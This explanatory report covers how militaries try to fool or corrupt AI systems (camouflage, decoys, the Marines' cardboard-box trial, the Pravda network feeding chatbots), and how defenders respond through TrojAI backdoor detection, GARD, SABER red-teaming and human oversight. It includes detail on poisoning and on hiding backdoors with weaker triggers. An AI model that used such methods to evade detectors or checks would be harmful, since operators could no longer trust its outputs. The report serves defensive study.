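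Russian commanders may not know whether the paint works either. Suppose drones hit 10% of green trucks on a route and 5% of striped ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, the Russians would need to record about 430 journeys by each kind of truck. They would also have to send both kinds at the same times and in the same weather. An army that paints its most exposed trucks first could easily find that striped trucks suffer heavier losses, even if the stripes protect them.

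### Tyres on Russian bombers

Russia had tried a similar idea on aircraft. In August 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres on the wings and fuselage of a Tu-95 bomber at Engels, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Tyres later appeared on other types, including Su-34 strike aircraft.

The War Zone, a military news site, argued in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) that the tyres were more likely meant to defeat missiles that recognise a target by its image than to shield the aircraft from small drones, as some observers thought. As evidence, it noted that Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP missiles, which use infrared cameras in the last stage of flight, and had begun using a land-attack version of its Neptune missile that reportedly has a similar seeker. Russia had also painted silhouettes of bombers on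 the tarmac at Engels, beside a real bomber covered in tyres.

The article treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation, but her remark was more limited. She was explaining why users need to be able to update recognition models quickly, according to CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, the transcript of a September 2024 discussion at the Washington think tank. She called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that gives many computer-vision models difficulty, and in that passage she did not mention Russia, any particular missile or a test. Her statement is good evidence that a senior official believed the trick could work against such models, but it does not show why Russian crews used it or whether it ever saved an aircraft.

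It is also uncertain whether the missiles' seekers count as AI. An older image-matching seeker compares its camera image with a stored picture of the target, and may contain no trained model. Tyres could disrupt a seeker with or without a trained model, because they break up the outline of the wing and, in infrared, warm and cool differently from metal. Paint is less reliable against an infrared camera. Newdick notes that patterns like those on the trucks may not affect infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. The black paint on some Russian warships in the Black Sea is more specialised. The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* describes it as made to suppress the ship's infrared signature, and suggests that it was meant to keep the Storm Shadow's software from finding a match.

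Moore worried most about the pace of the contest. If developers take six months to teach a model about tyres, she argued, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. The enemy's change costs little, so it is worthwhile even if it works only briefly.

### Ukraine's strike on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers with small drones hidden in trucks, in an operation called Spider's Web. Several news outlets reported that Ukraine had trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in a museum at Poltava, so the attack might look like a test of whether the tyres work against AI.

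CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* reports that Ukraine launched 117 drones and struck more than 40 aircraft at four bases. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds a fifth target, the Ukrainka base, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack the Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans* gives a lower figure from open sources, at least 22 aircraft destroyed or damaged. On these figures, Ukraine used about three to five drones for each aircraft hit.

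Those figures are weak evidence of how well the software worked, because people flew the drones. The pilots watched live video sent over Russian mobile phone networks, and an open-source autopilot kept the drones stable when the signal lagged. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said in a statement quoted by National Security Journal that the operation had combined "autonomous artificial intelligence algorithms and manual operator intervention". The statement does not specify whether the algorithms recognised aircraft, steered the final dive or only kept the drones level.

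The museum story is plausible but poorly sourced. Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*, attributes it to Clash Report, an online news account. National Security Journal credits the training to Ukraine's military intelligence agency, although the SBU ran the operation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* mentions reports that algorithms trained on museum aircraft helped in at least some of the attack. If these accounts all depend on the same original report, the repetition adds no support. CSIS thinks the museum aircraft were probably used as training data, and suggests that the models could have pointed operators to weak spots such as fuel tanks and missile pylons. But it finds no public confirmation that AI guided any of the strikes.

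If the story is true, the museum gave Ukraine training data that Russia could not tamper with. The exhibits had no tyres on them, though, and a model trained only on bare aircraft might have struggled with covered ones, as Moore described. But the tyres had been visible in published satellite pictures for 21 months, so Ukrainian engineers had plenty of time to add them to the training images.

Tyres did not protect the bomber fleet in this strike because the pilots had a video link and could recognise a large bomber however many tyres lay on it. The strike does not show whether tyres would confuse a drone that had to find the bomber without a pilot. Answering that would require knowing which aircraft had tyres and which attacks the software guided, then comparing hits and misses in each group.

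The 2026 war in Iran should offer better cases, because American forces used much more AI there, but there is no known, well-documented public case of Iranian deception causing an American model to fail. The false report about a Chinese ship was apparently a mistake. In the 2024 discussion, Moore said that tarpaulins and changes of vehicle might require a model to be updated in her command's region, but she did not identify an enemy that had fooled one. The lack of cases may reflect secrecy as much as a lack of successful attacks.

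### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The clearest success against a military AI comes from a trial in which Marines hid in a cardboard box to evade detection. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was developing the system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Paul Scharre recounts the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, based on what DARPA's Phil Root told him, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises it.

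A squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a detection system so engineers could collect training data. On the seventh day, the Marines had to reach the robot carrying the sensor and touch it without being detected. Eight tried, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two others hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

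This case is clearer than the battlefield cases. The target was unmistakably an AI system, the system failed, and the person who described the failure worked for the agency that built it and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. It is also fairly clear that the system failed because it had learned what a walking person looks like, and the Marines stopped looking like walking people. A human sentry would have noticed a moving box, especially with giggling coming from inside it.

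The result is still weak evidence of how often such disguises would work. If each Marine had only a 69% chance of getting through, all eight would succeed about one time in 20. The attempts also weren't independent, because some of the Marines moved in pairs. The published account includes no control group walking normally on the seventh day, so a reader can't separate the effect of the disguises from other reasons the detector might have missed people that day.

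The Marines had also provided the training data themselves, so they knew exactly which movements it included. An enemy squad facing an unfamiliar detector would have to guess. The system had only six days of training data, all from a single squad. Scharre told Task & Purpose that AI was advancing rapidly and that the test did not indicate what it could do in 2023. The disguises may well fail against a detector from 2026, but targets that behave unlike anything in the training data are still a problem.

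### From digital patterns to field conditions

The pattern experiments described earlier were better controlled than the Marine test, but their physical results come from civilian cars, scale models and clothing. No known public trial has measured how well a pattern or coating on an operational military truck or aircraft works against the detector an enemy uses, so a force considering such camouflage has to extrapolate from these experiments.

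The physical tests that Woo and Lee cite found that roof patches had an effect at about 40 metres, but that is close range for a drone searching a road. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a roof decal rarely worked from beyond 50 metres and was much less effective when it had to work from every view. Both limits matter in war because a truck driver cannot choose the distance or direction from which a drone first sees the truck.

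The effect of weather is harder to quantify. Fog reduces the contrast that a striped pattern depends on, snow can cover a roof decal completely, and mud soon hides both. These conditions don't necessarily help the detector, since a muddy truck in fog is hard to recognise anyway. But a success rate measured on a clean vehicle in good light is a poor guide for a commander to how the pattern would perform in Ukraine in February. After dark, a drone's infrared camera may not pick up the painted pattern at all.

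Trials of decoys would need to cover behaviour as well as appearance. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would be a waste of money if an enemy's algorithms could immediately filter it out. He wanted decoys to imitate an aircraft's signature and its "pattern of life", the refuelling, maintenance and movement around a real one. His remarks, quoted in a 2024 article in The War Zone, show what the Air Force was considering but include no test results.

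### The Pravda network

The largest apparent attempt to corrupt AI with false text involves civilian chatbots. The Pravda network's roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspected that they were meant for the software that collects text for AI models.

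In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. Its staff put each claim to each chatbot as a neutral question, as a leading question and as a request from someone trying to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their 450 answers. Seven of the ten cited the network's articles as sources.

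A later academic study, *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, 2025), tested four chatbots and found much lower rates. About 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, in most cases with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The questions probably explain part of the difference. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and a third of its prompts openly asked for help in spreading them. Its 33% figure therefore measures how chatbots perform under pressure and is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see.

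Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues attribute the references to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. To take an invented example, suppose a search tool picks ten pages at random from everything written about an event, and the network has published 150 copies of a false story. If there are 10,000 genuine pages, about one search in seven will return a false one. If there are only five genuine pages, nearly all ten results will be false. Real search engines rank pages by quality, but this helps only if someone has written a good source.

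The explanation also affects whether this counts as data poisoning. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article has usually found it by searching the web while answering. In that case, the false text is in the search results, and the model's weights may be unaffected. Removing the sites from the search index would then solve much of the problem, whereas text absorbed in training is far harder to remove. Neither study could establish how much the network had changed the models.

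It is unclear whether the operators set out to influence AI. NewsGuard quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told an audience there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His remark shows that the idea was circulating among pro-Russian propagandists, but flooding the web also serves older purposes, such as raising a story's rank in search results.

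For a military, data voids are the most worrying part of the result, because questions such as whether a particular bridge is still standing, or which unit moved through a village last night, often have few public sources. A decision-support system that searched the open web would be exposed in the same way as the chatbots, and one limited to vetted reports would be much less exposed. Nobody has publicly shown that the Pravda network reached a military system of either kind.

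### Which methods have evidence from combat?

Jamming has the strongest combat record, and its success against radio links helps explain why so many drones now carry machine vision. Decoys have also clearly worked in combat against air defences and human observers. They can reasonably be expected to fool recognition software too, and the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe suggests that they do, but no public account from a war separates the software's mistakes from those of the people using it.

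Armies have used paint and tyres in combat but have not published any measured effect on AI. The evidence that altered appearance makes models fail comes from trials. The trial with the Marines involved simple disguise, and the experiments on cars and clothing involved calculated patterns. The simple methods seem more promising for an army in the field, since soldiers can improvise them in an afternoon and replace them when they stop working.

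Data poisoning and backdoors have worked in experiments on civilian models, and the Pravda network shows that false text can reach civilian chatbots through search. There is no public evidence that poisoned training data, planted backdoors, stolen copies of models or hostile instructions in documents have succeeded against a military system, either in combat or in a trial. A successful attacker would have more reason to conceal these methods than any others. Unlike a striped truck, which anyone with a camera can see, a poisoned data set could remain undiscovered long after the war in which it was used.

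## How does the expectation of attack change the design of military AI?

Engineers who expect an enemy to interfere with their AI have to plan for decoys and jamming, which armies already use, and for methods such as poisoning, which have no public record of success against a military system. Defense One recommends that American planners protect the records of where data came from, detect anomalies, keep safe fallbacks and monitor models in the field. Each measure protects against only some attacks. Each also adds weight, uses power, costs money, takes time or causes missed targets, and several make a different attack easier.

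### Several kinds of sensor

Software that compares data from several kinds of sensor can expose simple decoys, such as a plywood gun that appears cold on a thermal camera. It can also keep working when the enemy dazzles one sensor or paints a pattern that only one sensor detects.

How much the comparison helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors. In the earlier example of 12 guns and 36 decoys, the enemy's model flagged 90% of the guns and 60% of the decoys, so only one report in three was real. Suppose the enemy's drones now carry three sensors, each with those same rates, and that each sensor errs independently of the others. If the software reports an object when at least two sensors flag it, the chance of a report is

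$$3r^2(1-r) + r^3$$

where $r$ is the chance that any one sensor flags the object. The first term is the chance that exactly two sensors flag it, and $r^3$ is the chance that all three do. For guns, $r$ is 0.9 and the result is 97.2%. For decoys, $r$ is 0.6 and the result is 64.8%. The drones miss fewer guns than before, but still only one report in three is real, although every drone now carries two more sensors.

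A stricter rule would require all three sensors to agree. The software would then report 72.9% of the guns and 21.6% of the decoys, so about 53% of its reports would be of real guns. It would miss 3.3 guns on average, compared with 1.2 for a single sensor.

Both results assume that a decoy which fools one sensor is no more likely to fool the others. Suppose the enemy instead builds decoys that copy every signature at once, so that any decoy that fools one sensor fools all three. The rate for decoys then stays at 60% under every rule.

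| Rule for reporting | Guns reported (of 12) | Independent decoys reported (of 36) | Share real | All-signature decoys reported (of 36) | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10.8 | 21.6 | 33% | 21.6 | 33% |
| Two of three | 11.7 | 23.3 | 33% | 21.6 | 35% |
| All three | 8.7 | 7.8 | 53% | 21.6 | 29% |

Against these better decoys, the strict rule produces a worse list than a single camera, because it discards real guns without removing any more decoys. According to Defense One, the Chinese company Huaqin Technology already markets camouflage that hides an object from radar, infrared and ordinary cameras at the same time, and JX Gauss advertises full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. These are the sellers' claims, and nobody has published how often the products fool a model.

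Extra sensors therefore help only if they are hard to fool at the same time. Suppose an engineer keeps the camera but replaces the other two sensors with one that flags 90% of guns and only 20% of decoys, because it measures something the enemy can't cheaply imitate. If the software requires both sensors to agree, and they err independently, it reports 9.7 guns and 4.3 decoys, so about 69% of the reported targets are real guns.

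Adding a sensor also shortens flights. A drone with a 100 watt-hour battery that uses 200 watts in the air can fly for 30 minutes. If another sensor and its processor draw 20 watts, and the motors use another 20 to carry them, the flight lasts 25 minutes. The army would need a fifth more drones to watch the same front.

### Hardening the model and screening what it sees

Engineers can also make the model itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, they alter pictures to fool their own model while it is learning, add those pictures to the training data with the correct labels, and repeat. The model gradually stops relying on the details that the attack exploited. This mainly counters evasion by calculated patterns, and does little against a decoy that looks like a gun in every respect the camera can measure.

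Training a model to resist attack can take more than ten times the resources of ordinary training and usually makes the model less useful, according to *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review written with civilian infrastructure in mind. An army that needs one day to retrain an ordinary model might need more than ten days to retrain a hardened one, and the enemy could have changed its camouflage by then.

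A second weakness of hardening is that a defence often works only against the attack its designers had in mind. DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) to find defences against broad classes of attack. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes budget documents that called existing defences "brittle", partly because researchers had tested them badly. As an example of an attack, Matt Turek, a deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of GARD, described a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus.

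GARD produced defensive algorithms and, perhaps more usefully, ways of testing them. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a virtual testbed; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which developers can use to attack and defend their own models; and APRICOT, a collection of images for studying physical patches in real scenes. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 financial year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Turek described the defences as state of the art, but DARPA has not published a figure for how much they would protect a fielded weapon.

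A cheaper approach is to leave the model unchanged and screen its inputs. Screening software measures how much each new picture differs from the training pictures and holds back any that are too unusual for the model to judge. A truck with zebra stripes might score 0.2 for "truck" and drop off the list of detected objects, but the screen could still flag something unusual on the road. It can also catch problems that no enemy caused, such as mud on the lens or the first snow of winter.

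The main drawback of screening pictures for enemy patterns is false alarms. If drones send 10,000 ordinary pictures an hour and the screen wrongly holds back 1% of them, staff must check 100 extra pictures every hour. If they loosen the threshold, more of the enemy's patterns get through. An enemy who knows about the screen can also design patterns that pass it. Li and colleagues cite attackers who restored a high success rate against one type of defence by changing the size of their steps.

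Such screens also fail to detect the theft of a model, so Li and colleagues favour active methods, such as planting bait inside the model to attract attackers and reveal the attempt. This would be difficult on a battlefield, where the enemy may query a model by driving trucks past its sensors.

Some defenders want AI to respond to attacks as well as detect them. The US Army's Project Griffin is meant to feed data from the Army's network sensors to AI agents and let them act against intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official who worried that vulnerable agents "roaming around" the network would make things worse, because an enemy could attack them. The same objection applies to any security software, though less strongly.

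### Knowing where the data came from

Poisoning needs a different kind of protection, which starts before training. For every picture, engineers can record who took it, where and when, who labelled it, and every change made since. They can also store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. Altering even one pixel changes the code. If an intruder later swaps labels or inserts pictures, the data will no longer match the records, unless the intruder can alter those too.

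Good records can't reveal a deception that happened in front of the camera. In the red-star example, every photograph is genuine, and its record would correctly show that an honest analyst photographed a real enemy vehicle. Someone would have to ask why every vehicle in the collection has a star, and whether the enemy wanted the stars to be photographed.

Records are more useful after someone becomes suspicious. Suppose an enemy has placed 250 poisoned pictures among a million, and an inspector checks 10,000 at random, which takes about 28 hours at ten seconds each. The inspector has a 92% chance of drawing at least one poisoned picture. If the records show which supplier it came from, engineers can remove everything else from that supplier and retrain. But Hershkovitz warns that poisoned samples designed to look valid are hard to screen out. If the inspector recognises only one in ten of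 them, the chance of finding any falls to 22%.

The main drawbacks of a strict rule on the origin of data are the labour it requires and the loss of data an army could otherwise use. The rule would exclude much of the public internet and many older military archives whose origin nobody recorded. This would do the most harm where data is already scarce, as it is for underwater sensors.

Hershkovitz concludes that no single layer of defence will reliably stop poisoning, and that those responsible for a system should assume some will get through. Their aim is then to know how far to trust each source and what to do when they can no longer trust it. This is more realistic than promising clean data, but a commander may still have a model that contains a backdoor.

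### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

An army that buys a model may never see its training data. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, therefore set up a programme called TrojAI to find backdoors by examining the finished model. The programme began in 2020, and from 2022 it also looked for ways to remove backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main detection methods.

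Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. Engineers train a detector on many models known to be clean or poisoned, then apply it to the suspect model. This is fast and needs no test pictures, but it works less well on larger models because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant among so many weights.

Trigger inversion starts from a wrong answer and searches, much as an attacker would, for a pattern or phrase that makes the model give it. If the software finds a small patch that makes the model label pictures of many different vehicles as "truck", the model is suspect. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the more successful method, especially for the larger models, but it takes far more computing power.

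Both methods raise false alarms, which is a serious problem. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of clean models. Among 1,000 models, it would flag 9 with backdoors and 99 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right. A buyer who rejected every flagged model would mostly be rejecting clean ones.

Some false alarms are still useful. TrojAI's researchers found "natural Trojans", accidental shortcuts like the sand behind the howitzer in the earlier example. An enemy who discovers one can use it like a planted trigger without having touched the training data. A detector that flags one has therefore found a real weakness, even if nobody planted it.

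An attacker may also be able to hide a backdoor by making it less reliable. In one round of TrojAI's tests on language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated poisoned models from clean ones when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tried the detectors on a small set of models whose triggers worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst was roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round, on smaller question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference. An enemy that needs only some of its vehicles to get past might accept a less reliable trigger.

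Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model's ordinary performance as an unsolved scientific problem. Engineers who find a backdoor can retrain the model or cut out suspicious parts, but they can't be certain that nothing remains. For a recognition model on a drone, the safest response may be to discard it and train another on better-documented data. An army can afford this more easily than a company can afford to retrain a large language model.

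TrojAI has ended. The programme did not test reasoning models, AI agents or models with more than seven billion weights, so its results don't cover the models now central to military staff work. Reese and colleagues say that large language models make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

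### Fast retraining

Preparation can't cover every disguise, so engineers also need to be able to update a model quickly when new ones appear. They have to collect and label pictures of the new paint or decoy, retrain the model, test it and load it onto every drone.

The value of fast retraining depends on how often the enemy changes its appearance. If the enemy repaints its trucks every 30 days and retraining takes 20, the model is up to date for only ten days in every 30. Cutting retraining to five days raises that to 25. If the enemy repaints every ten days, a model that takes 20 days to retrain is always out of date. The slow steps are often collecting pictures and testing the model, which faster computers do little to speed up.

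An army in a hurry will want to cut testing, which is dangerous. New training can make a model worse at tasks it had already learned, a problem that Li and colleagues list among the main obstacles to systems that keep learning. For example, a model that has just learned to recognize striped trucks may have become worse at recognizing plain ones. The enemy may also have tampered with the new footage. Kunertova recommends a clear boundary between periods of training and periods of use, so that engineers can isolate poisoned data before it spreads. This boundary slows retraining. A sensible compromise would be to keep a fixed set of trusted test pictures, run every new version against it, and keep the previous version ready to reload.

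### Secrecy and variety of models

Secrecy makes it harder for an enemy to build an accurate copy of a model and practise attacks on it. Kunertova wants NATO to hide the inner workings of its sensitive AI from opponents and to limit how many people can access a model's basic parameters. Secrecy can't fully protect a model that the enemy can observe in use or recover from a crashed drone.

Secrecy also keeps out people who might find the flaws before an enemy does. IARPA posted the results of its TrojAI contests on a public leaderboard and released the data sets, and DARPA gave away GARD's tools, because both agencies wanted help from outside researchers. Armies could share testing methods while keeping their weights and training data secret, but they would still have to find enough cleared staff to run the tests.

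Using a variety of models limits the damage when secrecy fails. Identical models share the same flaws, so an army could load differently trained models onto different drones. TrojAI offers some support for this principle, since combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from any one team.

It is hard to predict how much protection an army gains from using different models, because Shrestha and colleagues found that one roof decal lost most of its effect on a related model while another did not. Models that share training pictures will probably share blind spots, and models adapted from the same public one may inherit the same backdoor. Real variety requires separate training data and separate suppliers. An army with five models must also retrain and test all five each time the enemy changes its paint, and some of its drones will carry a model worse than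 the best one available.

### Operating without links, and with less AI

The usual answer to jamming is to put the recognition software on the drone itself. The same approach works for ground vehicles. DARPA's RACER vehicles drove off-road without GPS or routes mapped in advance, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

Running the model on the drone has drawbacks beyond the extra computer and battery. A model small enough for a drone is generally less accurate than one that runs in a data centre. Every drone that crosses the front carries a copy of the weights that the enemy could recover. New versions have to be loaded before take-off, and no one at headquarters can correct a mistake during the flight. An army that avoids jamming by removing the link therefore gives up some of its protection against decoys and theft.

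The alternative is to protect the links. Kunertova suggests laser communications, radios that can change how they transmit, and drones or balloons that relay messages when equipment on the ground fails. She also wants research into better shielding for electronics, but notes that shielding adds cost and weight and reduces endurance, which conflicts with the trend towards cheap weapons. A $6,000 drone may not be worth shielding if an army can send three instead.

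Engineers must also decide what the system does when its defences detect trouble. It can switch to a fallback mode, which is a simpler way of working. A drone whose sensors disagree might stop identifying targets and only send pictures, or fly home. Li and colleagues include such backup and safe modes under recovery, one of the four qualities in their definition of resilience. The others are robustness to ordinary disturbance, defence against attack, and the ability to improve with experience. They find that researchers have concentrated on robustness and defence and neglected recovery. Existing repair methods often need extra clean data or a second model, which makes them hard to run in real time.

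An enemy that knows what triggers a fallback can exploit it. If drones fly home whenever two sensors disagree, an enemy could send them away by putting a few heaters under camouflage nets. A less drastic response, such as moving the suspected target down the commander's list, gives the attacker less to gain but also provides less protection.

Without its AI, a command post falls back on maps, radios and people. Kunertova wants NATO to maintain secondary systems for passing information and to rehearse with them, instead of making a digital copy of every procedure. The staff may be the hardest part to keep. One corps used Maven to do with 20 people what once took 2,000. A corps with so few staff can switch the software off, but it can't return to the old way of working at anything like the old pace. An accurate estimate of what AI saves would subtract the cost of keeping trained staff in reserve.

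### Testing the whole system

DARPA's Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme attacks complete AI systems in the field to try to find out whether an enemy would get through their defences. Engineers can't tell this from a list of defences. According to DARPA's *SABER*, the programme exists because the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers have mostly tested their attacks in simulations or controlled settings.

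Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages the SABER programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model and too little on the rest of the system. SABER is therefore building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, with specialists in physical patterns, electronic warfare and hacking. They may use any of these skills to gain access, but they must affect the AI itself, so crashing a vehicle's radio would not count.

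DARPA planned about two years of work, with a series of exercises against unmanned ground vehicles followed by a similar series against drones. Its answers to prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) show how demanding the tests could be. The ground vehicles carry cameras and laser rangefinders, and the drones carry ordinary and thermal cameras. One bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor was enough, and DARPA replied that the attacking team would need to consider effects on several. The team will also try attacks with different amounts of knowledge about the system, from full access to almost none. DARPA will test poisoned data but does not guarantee that the defenders will train on it.

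These conditions would fill several gaps in the public evidence. Repeating an attack with less and less inside knowledge would show how much secrecy helps the defender, and attacking two kinds of sensor at once would show whether the independence assumed in the table holds for real equipment. However, SABER does not cover language models. It is meant to assess weaknesses rather than repair them, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders.

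SABER is still under way. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, and Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attack techniques and field tests. There are no known public results, and detailed ones may never appear because DARPA runs SABER at the Secret level and must approve any publication. Bastian told DARPA's news service that nobody has a well-developed way to assess fielded battlefield AI for these weaknesses, and that remains the case until the red team has done its work.

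### Is human oversight the remedy?

Many officials and analysts would address most of these problems by keeping a person in charge. Defense One calls it essential to keep people "decisively on top of the loop". The Chinese lieutenant general He Lei argued in 2024 that life-and-death decisions must stay with people. Kunertova's experts, however, judged people the most vulnerable element of military AI. If they are right, an army that relies on human oversight for its defence is depending on the most vulnerable part of the system.

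The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The experts were thinking of dangers such as phishing and manipulation, and a commander may well open a forged email yet still recognise Marines hiding under a cardboard box. Taking the commander out of the decision would not remove the human weakness either, because engineers, labellers and suppliers' staff can also open forged emails. Kunertova herself wants close human oversight and much better education about AI for commanders and policymakers.

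It is more useful to judge oversight by treating the reviewer as another sensor. Suppose a person reviews the single-camera list of 10.8 guns and 21.6 decoys, and rejects half of the decoys and a tenth of the guns. The list then has 9.7 guns and 10.8 decoys, so the share of real guns rises from 33% to 47% without adding weight to the drone. But if the reviewer sees only the thermal picture that fooled the software, a heated decoy may fool both. A reviewer who rejects a tenth of everything leaves the share at 33% and removes about one real gun from the list.

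The benefit of human review depends on whether people and software make different mistakes. They usually do when an attack uses stripes, a printed patch or a backdoor trigger to exploit a weakness peculiar to the model, because a person looking at the picture still sees a truck. Good decoys fool people too, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as tracks in the grass or a report from a patrol. When a model summarises reports, a reviewer without access to the originals can do little more than approve the summary.

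Designers can therefore make oversight much more useful. The screen could show the original picture beside the score, list which sensors agreed, and mark inputs that the software classified as unusual. It could also mix in some objects that the model rejected, because a reviewer who sees only the model's alerts cannot discover a truck it missed.

One reviewer checking 32 reports at 30 seconds each needs 16 minutes, and a gun that moves every five minutes will have left by then. Four reviewers could finish in four minutes, but each extra reviewer offsets some of the reduction in staff that the army bought the software to achieve. An enemy can also add decoys faster than an army can add trained reviewers. Human oversight is therefore weakest against saturation, because it forces reviewers to hurry, and an attacker might combine saturation with other methods for that reason.

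Exercises would show how much checking a staff can do. Kunertova recommends that they include ambiguous data, degraded sensors and deliberate manipulation, so that troops learn to question AI without losing tempo. Hershkovitz wants war games in which the software's output is plausible but unreliable, and *PLA Daily* has proposed much the same for Chinese officers. SABER may provide the best measurements, because DARPA intends to judge its red team partly by how much the attacks degrade the decisions of a person supervising the system.

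When there is no time to check each target, people can still decide in advance what the software may do. Kunertova suggests that NATO delegate some authority beforehand for very fast attacks. An army might let its software fire at incoming drones over its own positions but require approval for any vehicle on a road that civilians use. Once a drone is jammed, its operator no longer receives its output and can't question it, so human control consists only of the limits set before launch on where it flies, what it may attack and how long it may search.

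## How does the expectation of attack change what militaries buy and approve?

Engineers will build limits set before launch and other protections only if someone demands and pays for them. In the United States, officials can demand them when they write the requirement for a weapon, sign the contract, and approve the weapon for use. American rules already cover enemy interference at each of these points, but very little is public about how officials apply those rules.

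### An American weapon from requirement to fielding

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires such weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Its definition of failure includes jamming, false signals, decoys, cyberattacks and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. The directive binds the whole Pentagon, but it is not a law, and the department can rewrite it.

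On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that deadline passed on 3 September. *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, described the deadline as a chance to build human control into the weapons themselves. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

If the army in the artillery example arms its drones and lets them attack any howitzer they recognise, the drones become autonomous weapons. Senior officials must then approve them before full development and again before fielding.

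Procurement starts with a requirement, which is easy to get wrong. If the only requirement is that the drones recognise 90% of howitzers, a supplier can meet it with the model from the earlier calculation, which also flagged 60% of the decoys. Against 12 guns and 36 decoys, two attacks in three would hit a decoy. A better requirement would also limit the share of decoys attacked and describe how good those decoys are. The directive doesn't list which countermeasures are "realistic and practicable", so a weak weapon can appear compliant if its programme assumes a clumsy enemy.

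Three officials then review the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Among other things, they check that the test plans cover possible enemy action. A second review takes place before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research and engineering. These reviewers must verify that tests have covered enemy action, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings and data.

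The tests between the two reviews can require many trials. If a disguise fools the drone with probability $p$, the chance that the drone passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that $p$ is below 5%, testers need 59 trials in a row without a failure, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Ten disguises would take 590 trials. If the budget covers only ten trials per disguise, passing all ten would rule out only failure rates above about 26% at the same confidence level. Simulation can supply more trials, but only of tricks that its designers thought of.

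A modified weapon also needs a new review, before development and again before fielding, if the expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the earlier approval. This is sensible, but it could leave the army behind an enemy that repaints its guns every 30 days. If retraining took five days and the two reviews took 60, each model would be out of date by the time it was approved. A first approval that covered a range of paint schemes would avoid this. The directive was clearly written with frequent changes in mind, since it also requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data.

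The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate testing requirements, so a weapon that skips review should still be tested, but the senior officials would not have to check the results.

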